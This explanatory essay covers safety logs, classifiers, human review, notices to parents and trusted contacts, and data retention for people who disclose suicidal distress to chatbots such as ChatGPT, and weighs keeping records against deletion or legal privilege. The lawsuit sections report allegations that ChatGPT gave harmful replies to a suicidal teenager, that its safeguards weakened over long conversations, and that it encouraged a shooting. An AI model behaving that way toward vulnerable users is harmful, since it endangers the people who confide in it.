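# Safety logs and the privacy of people who disclose distress to AI chatbots

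## What is recorded when someone tells a chatbot they are in distress

AI chatbots include general assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, and companion apps, which play the part of a friend or partner. People use both to talk about suicidal thoughts, self-harm and mental illness. The company that runs the chatbot keeps a written record of these conversations on its servers. Software scans them for signs of danger, and in some cases the company's staff or contractors read them.

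When a chatbot gives a suicidal user a harmful reply, the stored text may be the only evidence of what went wrong, and engineers need it to fix the system. But it can also end up in court or in a data leak, and people who fear this may stop confiding in the chatbot. People disagree about what to do. Some want companies to keep full conversations so that investigators can trace failures. Others want early deletion, or a legal privilege like the one that keeps conversations with a therapist out of evidence. Still others hope to count failures without anyone reading the conversations.

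Much of the argument concerns two records, the transcript and the safety incident log. A transcript is the stored text of a conversation between a user and a chatbot. A safety incident log is the record a company makes when its software flags a conversation as a possible serious risk. It includes what triggered the flag, who reviewed it, what they decided and how the chatbot had replied. ChatGPT is a good example because OpenAI has described its process in a series of posts since August 2025.

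### How common these conversations are

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of all messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking or intent. Possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared among 0.07% of weekly users, and signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot among 0.15%. Some users fall into more than one group, so adding the shares would overstate the total.

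These small shares represent many people. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If the October share of 0.15% still held, that would be about 1.35 million people a week. This figure is rough, and OpenAI warned that its estimates could change materially as its methods improved and its users changed.

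A percentage like this is an aggregate statistic, the least revealing kind of record because it identifies no one. But OpenAI produced it partly from real conversations, so software or people first had to sort individual messages by what they seemed to show about someone's state of mind.

The sorting also often flags the wrong messages, because the signs it looks for are rare. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful fraction of unsafe conversations. Suppose a classifier (a model that sorts text into categories) catches 95% of messages with suicidal signs and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a million messages, at OpenAI's rate of 0.05%, 500 contain such signs, and the classifier catches 475 of them. It also flags 9,995 of the other 999,500, so only about one flag in 22 is correct.

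The 95% and 1% figures are hypothetical, and OpenAI's post doesn't include these rates for its own classifiers. But any detector of something this rare has the same problem. A company that logs every flag may hold a long list of people marked as possibly suicidal, most of whom were not suicidal.

### From message to flag

When an adult tells ChatGPT that they have been thinking about ending their life, the message goes to OpenAI's servers and becomes part of the transcript, along with ChatGPT's reply. The transcript reveals more than any other record because it contains the person's own words and whatever else they mentioned, which might include a diagnosis, an employer or a partner's name.

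Automated systems then examine the text. *Our commitment to community safety* (OpenAI, 2026) lists classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists, and hash-matching, which compares files with the digital fingerprints of known prohibited material. A classifier typically produces a score, which triggers a response if it exceeds a threshold. OpenAI admitted in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that ChatGPT had let through some content it should have blocked, usually because a classifier had underestimated the content's severity.

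A stored score is much shorter than a transcript but can still be sensitive. A high self-harm score on an account is a guess about the account holder's health, stored without the context needed to check it, such as whether the person was writing a novel or asking on behalf of a friend.

OpenAI trains ChatGPT to respond with empathy, withhold instructions for self-harm and direct people to help (the 988 crisis line in the United States and the Samaritans in the United Kingdom). OpenAI has acknowledged that this training can become less reliable in long conversations. ChatGPT might correctly point to a hotline when someone first mentions suicide but, many messages later, give an answer that violates its safeguards. An investigator who had only the classifier's score or the last few messages could easily miss this failure, which is visible in the whole transcript.

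### Human review and the police

OpenAI treats threats to other people differently from threats to oneself. When its systems flag possible violence, trained staff review the exchange, the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's behaviour over time. OpenAI says that these reviewers have limited access to user information and work within secure systems under confidentiality rules. They can dismiss the flag, refer the case for closer investigation or ban the account, and the user can appeal. OpenAI notifies the police if a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, even if the user has not specified a target, a method or a time.

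The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports that a tiny group has to go through millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing content. A woman in the piece called Sarah used to feel she read people's diaries for a living.

Each review adds the reviewer's decision to the file. The decision may be only a few words, such as "low risk" or "banned", but it can do a person more harm than a score, because it looks like the finding of someone who knew the facts. Such findings are less reliable than they look. In *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today*, Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together AI companies and outside groups, lists as an unsolved problem that any risk assessment has low power to predict real suicide or self-harm. Even clinicians who rated chatbot replies for OpenAI in 2025,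 a different and arguably easier task, agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

The clearest statement on police referrals for self-harm is from August 2025, when OpenAI wrote that it was "currently not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement", citing the uniquely private nature of ChatGPT conversations. A month later, in *Introducing parental controls* (2025), OpenAI said it was working out when to make an exception for teenagers and contact the police or other emergency services, for example if it detected an imminent threat to life and could not reach a parent. In its April 2026 post, OpenAI reserves police referrals for harm to others. For self-harm, it mentions crisis lines, loved ones and, in the most serious cases, directing the user to emergency services. The post neither repeats nor withdraws the August 2025 statement, which probably still describes what happens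 to adults, although the word "currently" leaves OpenAI room to change the practice.

The April post also leaves unclear whether staff ever read the messages of a suicidal adult who threatens no one and has not signed up for any notification feature.

Numbers on this are scarce. On 30 October 2026, OpenAI published a post listed on its *Safety* news page as "Community safety report and new protections for teens". In the post, OpenAI only promises to publish a report, as Constantin (2026) explains in *ChatGPT teen safety*. The first edition is due in early 2027 and will cover July to December 2026, with updates every six months after that.

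The post included one count, of more than 200 cases that the company referred to the police or other authorities from July to September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that this count is of little use. OpenAI gave no earlier quarter for comparison, no breakdown by country or agency, no number of arrests and no total of conversations from which the referrals came. The referrals concern possible violence, so the count also doesn't show how OpenAI handled people who were a danger only to themselves. The number of conversations staff read and the number of notices they sent to families and friends would be more useful for assessing that group's privacy. OpenAI has not listed the metrics that its report will contain, so it has not committed to publishing either figure.

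Police in Brazil arrested a farmer accused of talking with ChatGPT for two months about killing his young son and attacking the police. OpenAI had passed information to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody, and OpenAI has linked to the case as support for its claim that referrals disrupt violent plots. Rijo reports that the man's lawyer, who denies his guilt, argues that investigators received only the man's queries and none of ChatGPT's replies. If that is right, the investigators had too little of the record to tell what the chatbot had encouraged or discouraged.

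### Notices to parents and trusted contacts

OpenAI has built two ways to alert someone a user knows when the user is at risk of self-harm. Both depend on human review, and OpenAI does not share the transcript in either case.

OpenAI's parental notices came first, in September 2025. Notifications are on by default once a parent and a teenager link their accounts. If software detects prompts that indicate a serious self-harm concern, a small team of specially trained reviewers looks for signs of acute distress. If they find any, the parent gets an email, text message or push notification with links to sources of support. Since July 2026, OpenAI has also notified parents when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence. Parents cannot read the conversations and receive only the information they need to help keep the teenager safe, according to OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT*.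 Either side can unlink the accounts, but the parent is told if the teenager does. OpenAI accepted from the start that there would be false alarms and argued that it was better to alert a parent than to stay silent.

Outside testers have found missed alerts to be the more common error. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the American children's media organisation Common Sense Media, put more than 4,000 prompts to ChatGPT before and after OpenAI launched a teen version in August 2026. The institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new parent-linked accounts and got no alerts. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports an overall total of two alerts across 450 prompts. OpenAI disputed the findings and defended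 its process for linking accounts.

Outsiders cannot settle that dispute. The classifier may have failed to flag the messages, reviewers may have seen them and decided not to send a notice, or something may have gone wrong with accounts that testers had only just linked. Each problem needs a different fix, and a safety incident log would show which one occurred.

Trusted Contact is the equivalent for adults. OpenAI launched it in May 2026, and it is optional. The user names one adult, who has a week to accept. After that the process runs in a fixed order, which the company sets out in OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026):

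1. Automated monitoring detects that the user may be talking about self-harm in a way that suggests a serious safety concern.
2. ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify their contact, and suggests ways to start that conversation themselves.
3. A small team of specially trained people reviews the situation. The company aims to do this in under an hour.
4. If the reviewers see a serious concern, the contact receives a short message.

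The second step is unusual because the user learns of the review before it happens. OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* goes further, promising that if the user gets no such warning, no human will review the conversation and the contact will not be notified. The promise applies only to this feature. OpenAI describes no similar warning for a teenager whose messages reviewers read before a parent is notified, or for a user whose conversation is flagged by software for violence.

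The message to the contact includes the user's name and the fact that they discussed suicide in a way that may be a serious concern. OpenAI limits what it discloses by leaving out quotations and transcripts, but the message still reveals the most sensitive fact in the conversation. This is acceptable because the user chose the recipient in advance, though it also means the feature can only help people who planned ahead. Chatterjee (2026) noted in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find* that someone already in crisis might struggle to set it up.

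### Safety summaries

Suppose the adult in the example closes the conversation and opens a new one two days later to ask about medicine doses. The question looks ordinary unless you remember the earlier message, and ChatGPT would not have access to that message without some kind of record.

OpenAI uses a model trained for safety reasoning to write short factual notes, called safety summaries, about earlier conversations. ChatGPT can use these notes in later conversations if a serious safety concern comes up. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes the notes as narrow in scope and separate from the memory feature that personalises replies. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when to create a note, how much earlier context matters and how long the model should take it into account. Given a note, ChatGPT might withhold dosage details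 and try to calm the situation.

OpenAI tested the changes on conversations designed to imitate high-risk situations:

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement in safe responses, one long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Improvement in safe responses, across several conversations (GPT-5.5 Instant) | 39% | 52% |

The summaries are meant for the second row, since within a single conversation the model already has the earlier text. OpenAI did not publish the starting rates, so a 39% improvement could mean that safe responses rose from 30% to about 42%, or from 70% to about 97%. If the company meant percentage points, a 30% rate would have risen to 69%. The tests were also internal and used deliberately hard cases, so they are weak evidence of how often ordinary users benefit.

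In more than 4,000 evaluations by OpenAI, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. In everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference between replies with and without the notes.

The accuracy score deserves more attention than the relevance score, because a wrong note about suicidal intent could make ChatGPT respond cautiously to someone who had been discussing a film. The average of 4.34 means that some notes fell short of full marks. A safety summary also condenses the worst thing a person disclosed, perhaps into a couple of sentences, so a reader doesn't have to search the transcript for it. OpenAI's post describes no way for users to read, correct or delete the notes about them.

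### How long the records last

OpenAI's safety posts include few figures for how long the company keeps data. It keeps safety summaries "only for a limited time", but does not give a number of days or weeks. It keeps a trusted contact's name, email address and phone number for as long as it needs them to run the feature, and may keep some of this information longer for legal, security or abuse-prevention reasons. Its April 2026 description of flags and reviews gives no retention period for classifier scores, flagged transcripts or reviewers' decisions. A user who deletes a distressing conversation therefore cannot learn from these posts whether OpenAI also deletes the log about it. A legal hold, which is a duty to preserve records for a court case, overrides any retention period a company sets.

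## The case for keeping full conversation records

When a company deletes a distressing conversation, it protects the person who wrote it, but it also destroys evidence of how the chatbot replied, which bereaved families, regulators and company safety teams depend on. Families and their lawyers want to establish what a chatbot told someone before a death. Safety staff want to see risk that builds over weeks, which a single message may not reveal. Engineers want real examples of bad replies to train the model to do better.

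These groups value the records as proof, but seldom campaign for longer retention itself. The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI for damages and for changes to ChatGPT. The changes they want include age verification, parental consent and an automatic end to conversations about methods of self-harm, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025). Their lawyer, Jay Edelson, said the family "wants this to never happen again to anybody else".

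Several states subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026 over the safety of ChatGPT's users (ABC News, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm as IPO looms*, 2026), and eight state attorneys general sued the company on 14 October. They mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe when they were harmful (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). To prove this, the states need to show what ChatGPT told people. But they also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent, so some of their best evidence may be conversations that, by their own account, OpenAI should not have collected.

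### What the chatbot told Adam Raine

The transcript is often the only proof of what a chatbot wrote to someone in a given conversation. Investigators can usually examine a car after it fails, but a chatbot is harder to test afterwards because it can answer the same question differently each time and the company may have replaced the model.

The exact wording of a conversation matters in court. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that plaintiffs in these cases rely on long-standing legal claims such as negligence and strict product liability. The Raines argue that ChatGPT was a defective product because it did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect, and they can hardly make that argument without a record of its replies.

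Adam, who was 16, began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024 and later confided in it about his mental health. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, found the conversations when they searched his devices after his death. They allege in their *First Amended Complaint* that without that search, OpenAI's role "would have remained hidden forever".

The discovery supports keeping records, although it depended on luck. ChatGPT normally loads past conversations from OpenAI's servers, so parents who search a phone will generally find only what the company has kept and the user has not deleted. They must also be able to unlock the phone.

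The Raines allege that OpenAI's own moderation system flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. They say the flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. They also count 213 mentions of suicide by Adam and 1,275 by ChatGPT, and say ChatGPT's memory feature had stored Adam's age and his description of the chatbot as his "primary lifeline".

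How alarming this looks depends on the threshold. If OpenAI had sent staff only the messages that scored above 90%, they would have received 23 over the whole period, compared with 181 at a 50% threshold. At either threshold, the weekly rise shows up only if someone adds up the flags over time.

The Raines allege that OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation with Adam, even though the company could flag messages for human review and already blocked requests for copyrighted song lyrics. ChatGPT's replies sometimes included crisis resources, and the dispute is partly about whether that was enough.

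The source of the scores is also unclear. The Raines present them as a record of what OpenAI's systems tracked at the time. But Fortune (2025) reported the 377 flags the day after the family first sued, before the lawsuit could have forced OpenAI to hand over internal logs. OpenAI offers its Moderation API, a classifier for harmful content, to outside developers, so the lawyers may have run the recovered messages through it themselves. If they did, the scores show what OpenAI's technology could detect, but they don't prove that anyone at the company had a list of 377 flags. A safety incident log would show whether OpenAI's systems flagged the messages at the time.

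OpenAI relied on the same conversations in its November 2025 court response, arguing that a "full reading of his chat history" showed that ChatGPT had not caused Adam's death. According to Insurance Journal (2025), the company said that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. Edelson called the filing "disturbing" and accused OpenAI of trying to find fault in everyone else, including Adam.

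The family's count of 377 flags and OpenAI's count of 100 referrals could both be accurate, but neither shows whether the referrals came at the moments of greatest danger or what ChatGPT wrote immediately afterwards. To determine that, a court needs the full sequence of messages, including the parts each side would rather leave out. This is the best argument for keeping whole conversations instead of excerpts or scores.

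Keeping full records reduces privacy. OpenAI complained in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that Adam's family had quoted selectively, and said it had filed the transcripts under seal, so the public could not read them. By 17 December, the family had chosen to keep only a select portion sealed. Adam's parents therefore wanted more of the record made public than OpenAI did. But Adam cannot consent, and he also wrote about people who had no say in what he told ChatGPT.

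The Raines' case is still at an early stage. In early 2026, a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate it with 11 other lawsuits against OpenAI, and paused all 12 until a trial judge took over (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). By July there were about two dozen lawsuits, and plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50 (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved the lawyers who will lead the plaintiffs' side (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). No trial date or ruling on OpenAI's liability has been reported, so the Raines' claims remain allegations. The litigation could last years, and OpenAI will need to preserve the relevant evidence throughout.

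### Warning signs spread over weeks

Adam's parents say the last photograph he sent, hours before he died, scored 0% for self-harm risk. Anyone who had read his messages from the preceding months would have understood it differently. A classifier that scores each item separately can miss danger that is clear only from earlier messages, which is why safety teams want access to a user's history. OpenAI's safety summaries are meant to provide some of that context without the full transcript.

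The shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, is a harder test because people at OpenAI did review the shooter's account. Police say Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed eight people on 10 February 2026, six of them at a school, and then herself. The case concerns danger to others, so it applies to suicidal users only by analogy, but it raises the same basic question of whether staff who could see more would have acted sooner.

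Eight months earlier, in June 2025, an automated system had detected Van Rootselaar's account and OpenAI had sent it to human review, according to a letter that Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canadian ministers on 26 February (O'Leary, 2026). The reviewers had to decide whether she had broken the usage policy and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it to the police, because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold.

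About a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to alert the authorities, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) summarises in *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*. The ChatGPT messages had accumulated over several days, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, so staff had more than one alarming sentence to consider.

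Van Rootselaar then opened a second account. OpenAI had a system for catching banned users who return. But O'Leary wrote that the company found this account only after Van Rootselaar's name became public, and then gave it to the police. O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI had loosened its referral criteria in the preceding months, and that under the new rules it would refer the account it banned in June 2025.

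That admission weakens the argument that more storage would have helped in June. OpenAI already had the messages. A different threshold would lead to a different decision on the same messages, but keeping them longer would not have changed the threshold.

The second account is better evidence for retention. A reviewer who knew that a new user was someone the company had banned for violent messages would probably have taken fresh warning signs more seriously. But to make that connection, a company has to keep some record of what the person did and something that identifies them, such as an email address or device details. Spotting risk over time therefore requires the records that would expose someone most if they leaked. If the user were in despair, the company would be linking accounts to follow a person's illness.

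O'Leary promised to improve detection of repeat offenders, periodically reassess the thresholds for automated flags, and set up direct contacts with Canadian police. Only the first depends heavily on keeping more information about users. The other two are about how OpenAI uses the information it already has.

### Real conversations as training material

Tests that engineers write in advance may miss how a model fails in real use. The Raines' lawyers give an example from OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5. By their reading, GPT-4o, the model Adam used, scored 100% on handling requests for self-harm instructions when each test was a single question. Its score fell to 73.5% when OpenAI tested it over several turns. Someone reading long transcripts from real users would have had a good chance of noticing this weakness sooner.

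In October 2025, OpenAI described a five-step process for improving ChatGPT's replies to people in distress:

1. Map the different kinds of potential harm.
2. Measure them using evaluations, data from real conversations and user research.
3. Check the definitions and policies with outside experts in mental health and safety.
4. Retrain the model and change the product to reduce unsafe results.
5. Measure again, and make further changes if necessary.

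Real conversations help in the second step to reveal where the model goes wrong. OpenAI uses what it learns to write detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, to the features of sensitive conversations and to good and bad replies. It also checks live traffic after an update. For the October update to GPT-5, it reported the following results:

| Area | Fall in non-compliant replies in live traffic | Fall in undesired replies, rated by clinicians | Compliance on hard automated tests, before and after |
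|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 65% | 39% | 27% to 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | about 80% | 42% | 50% to 97% |

The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the percentages in the other two columns are relative to an earlier version of GPT-5. Percentages therefore can't be reliably compared across a row, though all three measures improved in every area.

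The clinicians' ratings deserve the most weight because human experts, rather than software, judged more than 1,800 replies. But OpenAI recruited these experts, and they sometimes disagreed, so their ratings are not a precise standard either.

An internal evaluation like this can show that one model does better than another on the same difficult conversations, but not how often an ordinary user gets a bad reply. OpenAI acknowledged that it chose test conversations because they were likely to produce failures.

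The live-traffic figures reflect everyday use more closely, but OpenAI has to detect a sensitive conversation before it can assess the reply. If its classifiers miss someone's distress, they will probably also miss a bad answer to that person. OpenAI judged compliance by its own taxonomies and did not report whether people who received better replies were any safer afterwards.

It is also hard to tell how much the stored conversations contributed to the improvement. OpenAI had expanded access to crisis hotlines and begun sending some sensitive conversations to safer models, and its clinicians had written ideal replies for the company to learn from. Any of these could explain part of the improvement. OpenAI did not publish a comparison with a model improved without real conversations, or say how many real conversations it had used.

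Real failures are still likely to be useful, particularly those that appear only after many messages. OpenAI built long test conversations from real-world scenarios, chosen because they were more likely to go wrong, and estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in longer conversations. But this argument justifies less storage than the other two. Engineers need a varied sample of failures rather than every user's history, and they may no longer need a failed conversation once they have turned it into a good test.

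### Keeping a record and acting on it

OpenAI had information about both Adam Raine and Van Rootselaar, but that did not prevent either tragedy. If the Raines' allegations are right, software detected Adam's distress for months and no person stepped in. In the Tumbler Ridge case, people reviewed the account and decided not to call the police. A company can store every message and still exercise no real oversight, in which case users give up privacy without gaining any protection.

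OpenAI's defence in another case shows that the law may not close this gap. A woman sued the company over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged it. OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

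If courts accept that argument, companies could collect warning signs for years with little legal pressure to respond to them. But if courts treat every flag as proof that a company knew about a danger, companies will have a reason to scan and keep less. Neither result would help a suicidal user much, so some critics want outside rules on when a company must act.

Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, says in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) that only those who profit from the technology inspect its safety systems. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, wants a national threshold for when AI companies must alert the authorities about a flagged user. Such a rule would be easier to apply to violence than to suicidal thoughts, where calling the police may not be the right response. Neither outside inspection nor an alert threshold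 would require a company to keep more transcripts.

A good argument for retention is that critics know about these failures only because the records existed. Adam's parents could read what ChatGPT had told him because nobody had deleted it. OpenAI still had some record of the account it had banned eight months earlier, so it could connect that account to Van Rootselaar. If it had erased everything after a month, it could have truthfully told Canadian investigators in February that it had nothing on her from June, and ministers would have had much less to ask about.

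Still, someone had to bring the records to light. In one case parents searched their son's devices, and in the other journalists reported on a debate inside the company, both after people had died. When a chatbot gives a harmful reply to someone who survives and tells nobody, relatives and reporters may have no reason to look for the transcript, and it can sit on a server without anyone learning from it.

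The lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge also show that a transcript can leave the most important question unanswered, in this case how OpenAI decided whether to contact the police. Seven victims' families sued the company in April 2026, and people who had been at the school filed another 30 complaints in September. According to Bond, the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators considered Van Rootselaar a credible threat and recommended contacting the police. They also allege that the company's global affairs team, which handles public relations and is led by Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in the original decision.

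Van Rootselaar's messages cannot settle who is right about that, but a safety incident log might if it recorded what the reviewers recommended, who made the final decision and why. Such a log could be much shorter than the transcript and reveal far less about the user. However, an investigator would still have to read the messages to judge whether the decision was reasonable, because an entry such as "threshold not met" would look the same whether they were vague or explicit.

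## The case for deleting early or granting legal privilege

In 2023 a teenager, identified in court records as R.K.C., sued Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube, alleging that their platforms had contributed to his social media addiction and mental health problems. The defence lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history, according to TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026). Mike Morgan, a partner at Morgan & Morgan, said that a fifteen-year-old may tell a chatbot things he would not tell a therapist or a parent, without realising that they could end up in a defence expert's report. Morgan also said the messages did not affect the outcome. R.K.C. settled with Snap, TikTok and YouTube and dropped his case against Meta.

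People who put confidentiality first propose two remedies. Companies could delete conversations early, so that no one can obtain them, or the law could make them privileged, like a therapist's notes, so that courts can't demand them. Deletion protects users from hackers and curious employees as well as from lawyers, while privilege applies only in legal proceedings and doesn't prevent leaks.

### Keeping less

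Data minimisation means collecting only the personal information a company needs and deleting it once the need has passed. In November 2025, OpenAI was fighting an order to give 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations to newspapers suing it over copyright, arguing that the order put its users' privacy at risk. "If they really cared about privacy, they wouldn't be collecting all this data," said Ryan Kriger, a University of Vermont lecturer who used to work on privacy at the US Federal Trade Commission, in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* (2025).

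The 20 million conversations were a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024, according to OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025), so even the newest were about a year old. If OpenAI had routinely deleted conversations after 30 days, it would have had few of them left, apart from any already under a legal hold. But a company has to delete conversations before a dispute starts, because a court can then order it to keep them, as one did earlier in 2025 when it made OpenAI preserve even the chats that users had deleted.

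Commercial use is a worry as well as lawsuits. A commentary in Psychiatric Times (2025) warns that a secret typed into a chatbot becomes the company's proprietary data, and that such data has enormous monetary value. The longer a company keeps these secrets, the more chances it has to use them in ways the user never expected.

In *Against an AI Privilege*, the law professor Ira Robbins proposes data-minimisation duties that a legislature could impose on companies. They would have to set short default retention periods and get users to opt in before training on their sensitive conversations. He also wants independent audits and penalties, because without them companies may offer what he calls "privacy theater".

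Minimisation has drawbacks for users too. Someone who talks to a chatbot every night may want it to remember the night before, and OpenAI's safety summaries depend on keeping some data. Kriger's principle can accommodate that, since remembering is a purpose the user can see. It is much harder to say how long a company needs a transcript for safety research, because the company can nearly always think of another study.

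### How many people a company would flag by mistake

The argument for keeping less applies to safety incident logs as well as transcripts, because false flags could affect millions of people.

Suppose 800 million people use ChatGPT in a week, OpenAI's figure in November 2025, and 0.15% of them, or 1.2 million, are at risk. Suppose also that a classifier catches 90% of the people at risk and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The classifier's rates are hypothetical.

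| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| At risk | 1.08 million | 0.12 million |
| Not at risk | 7.99 million | 790.81 million |

The classifier flags about 9.07 million people, and only about 12% of them are at risk. The company has a log entry linking the account of each of the other 7.99 million to suicide.

The longer a company keeps entries, the more mistaken ones it holds. At this rate, it would hold about 34 million mistaken entries at any time if it kept each one for 30 days, and about 415 million if it kept each one for a year, though many people would appear more than once.

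A better classifier would help a great deal. If it wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the people not at risk, about 57% of the people it flagged would be at risk, but it would still create about 800,000 mistaken entries a week. Human review could catch many of these, but strangers would then have to read the conversations of people who were not at risk.

A company that follows the minimisation principle would delete a flag, and any copy of the conversation attached to it, as soon as a reviewer found that the flag was wrong. The company could still count the classifier's errors, but it would lose the examples that engineers could use to make those errors less likely.

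### *Jaffee v. Redmond*

The second remedy, legal privilege, is based on a rule that American courts already apply to therapy. On 27 June 1991, Mary Lu Redmond, a police officer in Hoffman Estates, Illinois, answered a call about a fight and shot and killed Ricky Allen. She said he had been about to stab someone, but members of his family testified that he was unarmed when he came out of the building.

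Carrie Jaffee, the administrator of Allen's estate, sued Redmond and the village. After the shooting, Redmond had gone to about 50 counselling sessions with Karen Beyer, a licensed clinical social worker. Jaffee learned of the sessions and asked for Beyer's notes to use in cross-examining Redmond. Beyer and Redmond refused, even after the trial judge ordered them to comply. The judge told the jurors they could presume that the notes would have hurt Redmond's side, and the jury awarded $545,000. An appeals court overturned the verdict.

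In *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that the therapy notes were privileged. Justice John Paul Stevens reasoned that a doctor can often treat a physical illness from an exam and test results, but a therapist depends on what the patient is willing to say. The "mere possibility of disclosure" could keep a patient from saying it. He also thought courts would gain little by refusing the privilege, because patients who feared a lawsuit would stop making damaging admissions to their therapists and the evidence would never exist.

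The appeals court had wanted judges to weigh the patient's privacy against the need for evidence in each case. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that approach because patients need to know before they speak whether the law will protect what they say, and it called an uncertain privilege "little better than no privilege at all".

The privilege belongs to the patient, who can waive it. In a footnote, Stevens added that it must sometimes give way, for example if a therapist can avert a serious threat to the patient or others only by disclosing what the patient said. Federal courts have since disagreed about what that footnote allows. Some recognise an exception for dangerous patients, while others hold that a duty to warn is different from permission to testify in court, as the evidence-law text *§ 40.03 Psychotherapist-Patient Privilege* explains. Courts could draw the same distinction between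 a chatbot company alerting a crisis service and giving a prosecutor the transcript.

Some states also have a patient-litigant exception. Patients who rely on their own mental or emotional condition to support a claim or defence cannot use the privilege to keep the relevant therapy records from the other side. Without this exception, a plaintiff could claim that a company had caused their depression and hide notes showing that the depression began years earlier. R.K.C. had made his mental health part of his case, so even a privilege as strong as a therapy patient's might not have kept his ChatGPT history from the defence.

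### Whether the reasoning extends to a chatbot company

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already raised the idea of "AI privilege" while promoting an AI health-coaching venture, Business Insider reported. He raised it again in a post on 5 June 2025, writing that talking to an AI "should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor", as quoted in *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis* by the law professors Andrea Roth and Wexler. He later called it "very screwed up" that OpenAI might have to produce people's most sensitive conversations in a lawsuit, according to Quartz.

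That September, Altman (2025) wrote in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* that OpenAI was pressing policymakers to give conversations with AI the same level of protection as conversations with doctors and lawyers. He wanted exceptions under which automated systems would still look for serious misuse and the company might send the most critical risks, including threats to someone's life, to human reviewers.

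The historian Nils Gilman offers a more detailed proposal in a *New York Times* essay that also appeared as DT Next's *Chatbot confessions*. He would protect conversations in which someone seeks counsel or works through emotions, but not those used to plan or carry out crimes. Users could mark a session as protected in the app's settings. The company would have to disclose a conversation if it reasonably believed that the user was an immediate danger to themselves or others, or had already caused harm.

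That duty to disclose would remove protection from some of the people who need it most. A suicidal user could mark a session as protected, and the company might then have to report it because the user was honest. "Immediate danger" is a much narrower test than a classifier's flag, and Gilman does not suggest that software should decide alone. But a company that faced penalties for missing a case would have good reason to report doubtful ones, and in the example above most flags were wrong.

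The *Jaffee* ruling does give Gilman's argument some support. The justices extended the privilege to social workers partly because many social workers' clients were too poor to pay for a psychiatrist. Gilman argues that people similarly turn to chatbots because they lack a safe and affordable person to talk to. It would be odd to protect what people tell a therapist but not what people who can't afford one tell a chatbot.

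However, Beyer had a licence, and a chatbot does not. Robbins identifies four things that established privileges share:

- a trusting relationship between people
- a duty of confidentiality that someone can enforce against the listener
- communication for the purpose that the privilege protects
- a public benefit large enough to outweigh the lost evidence

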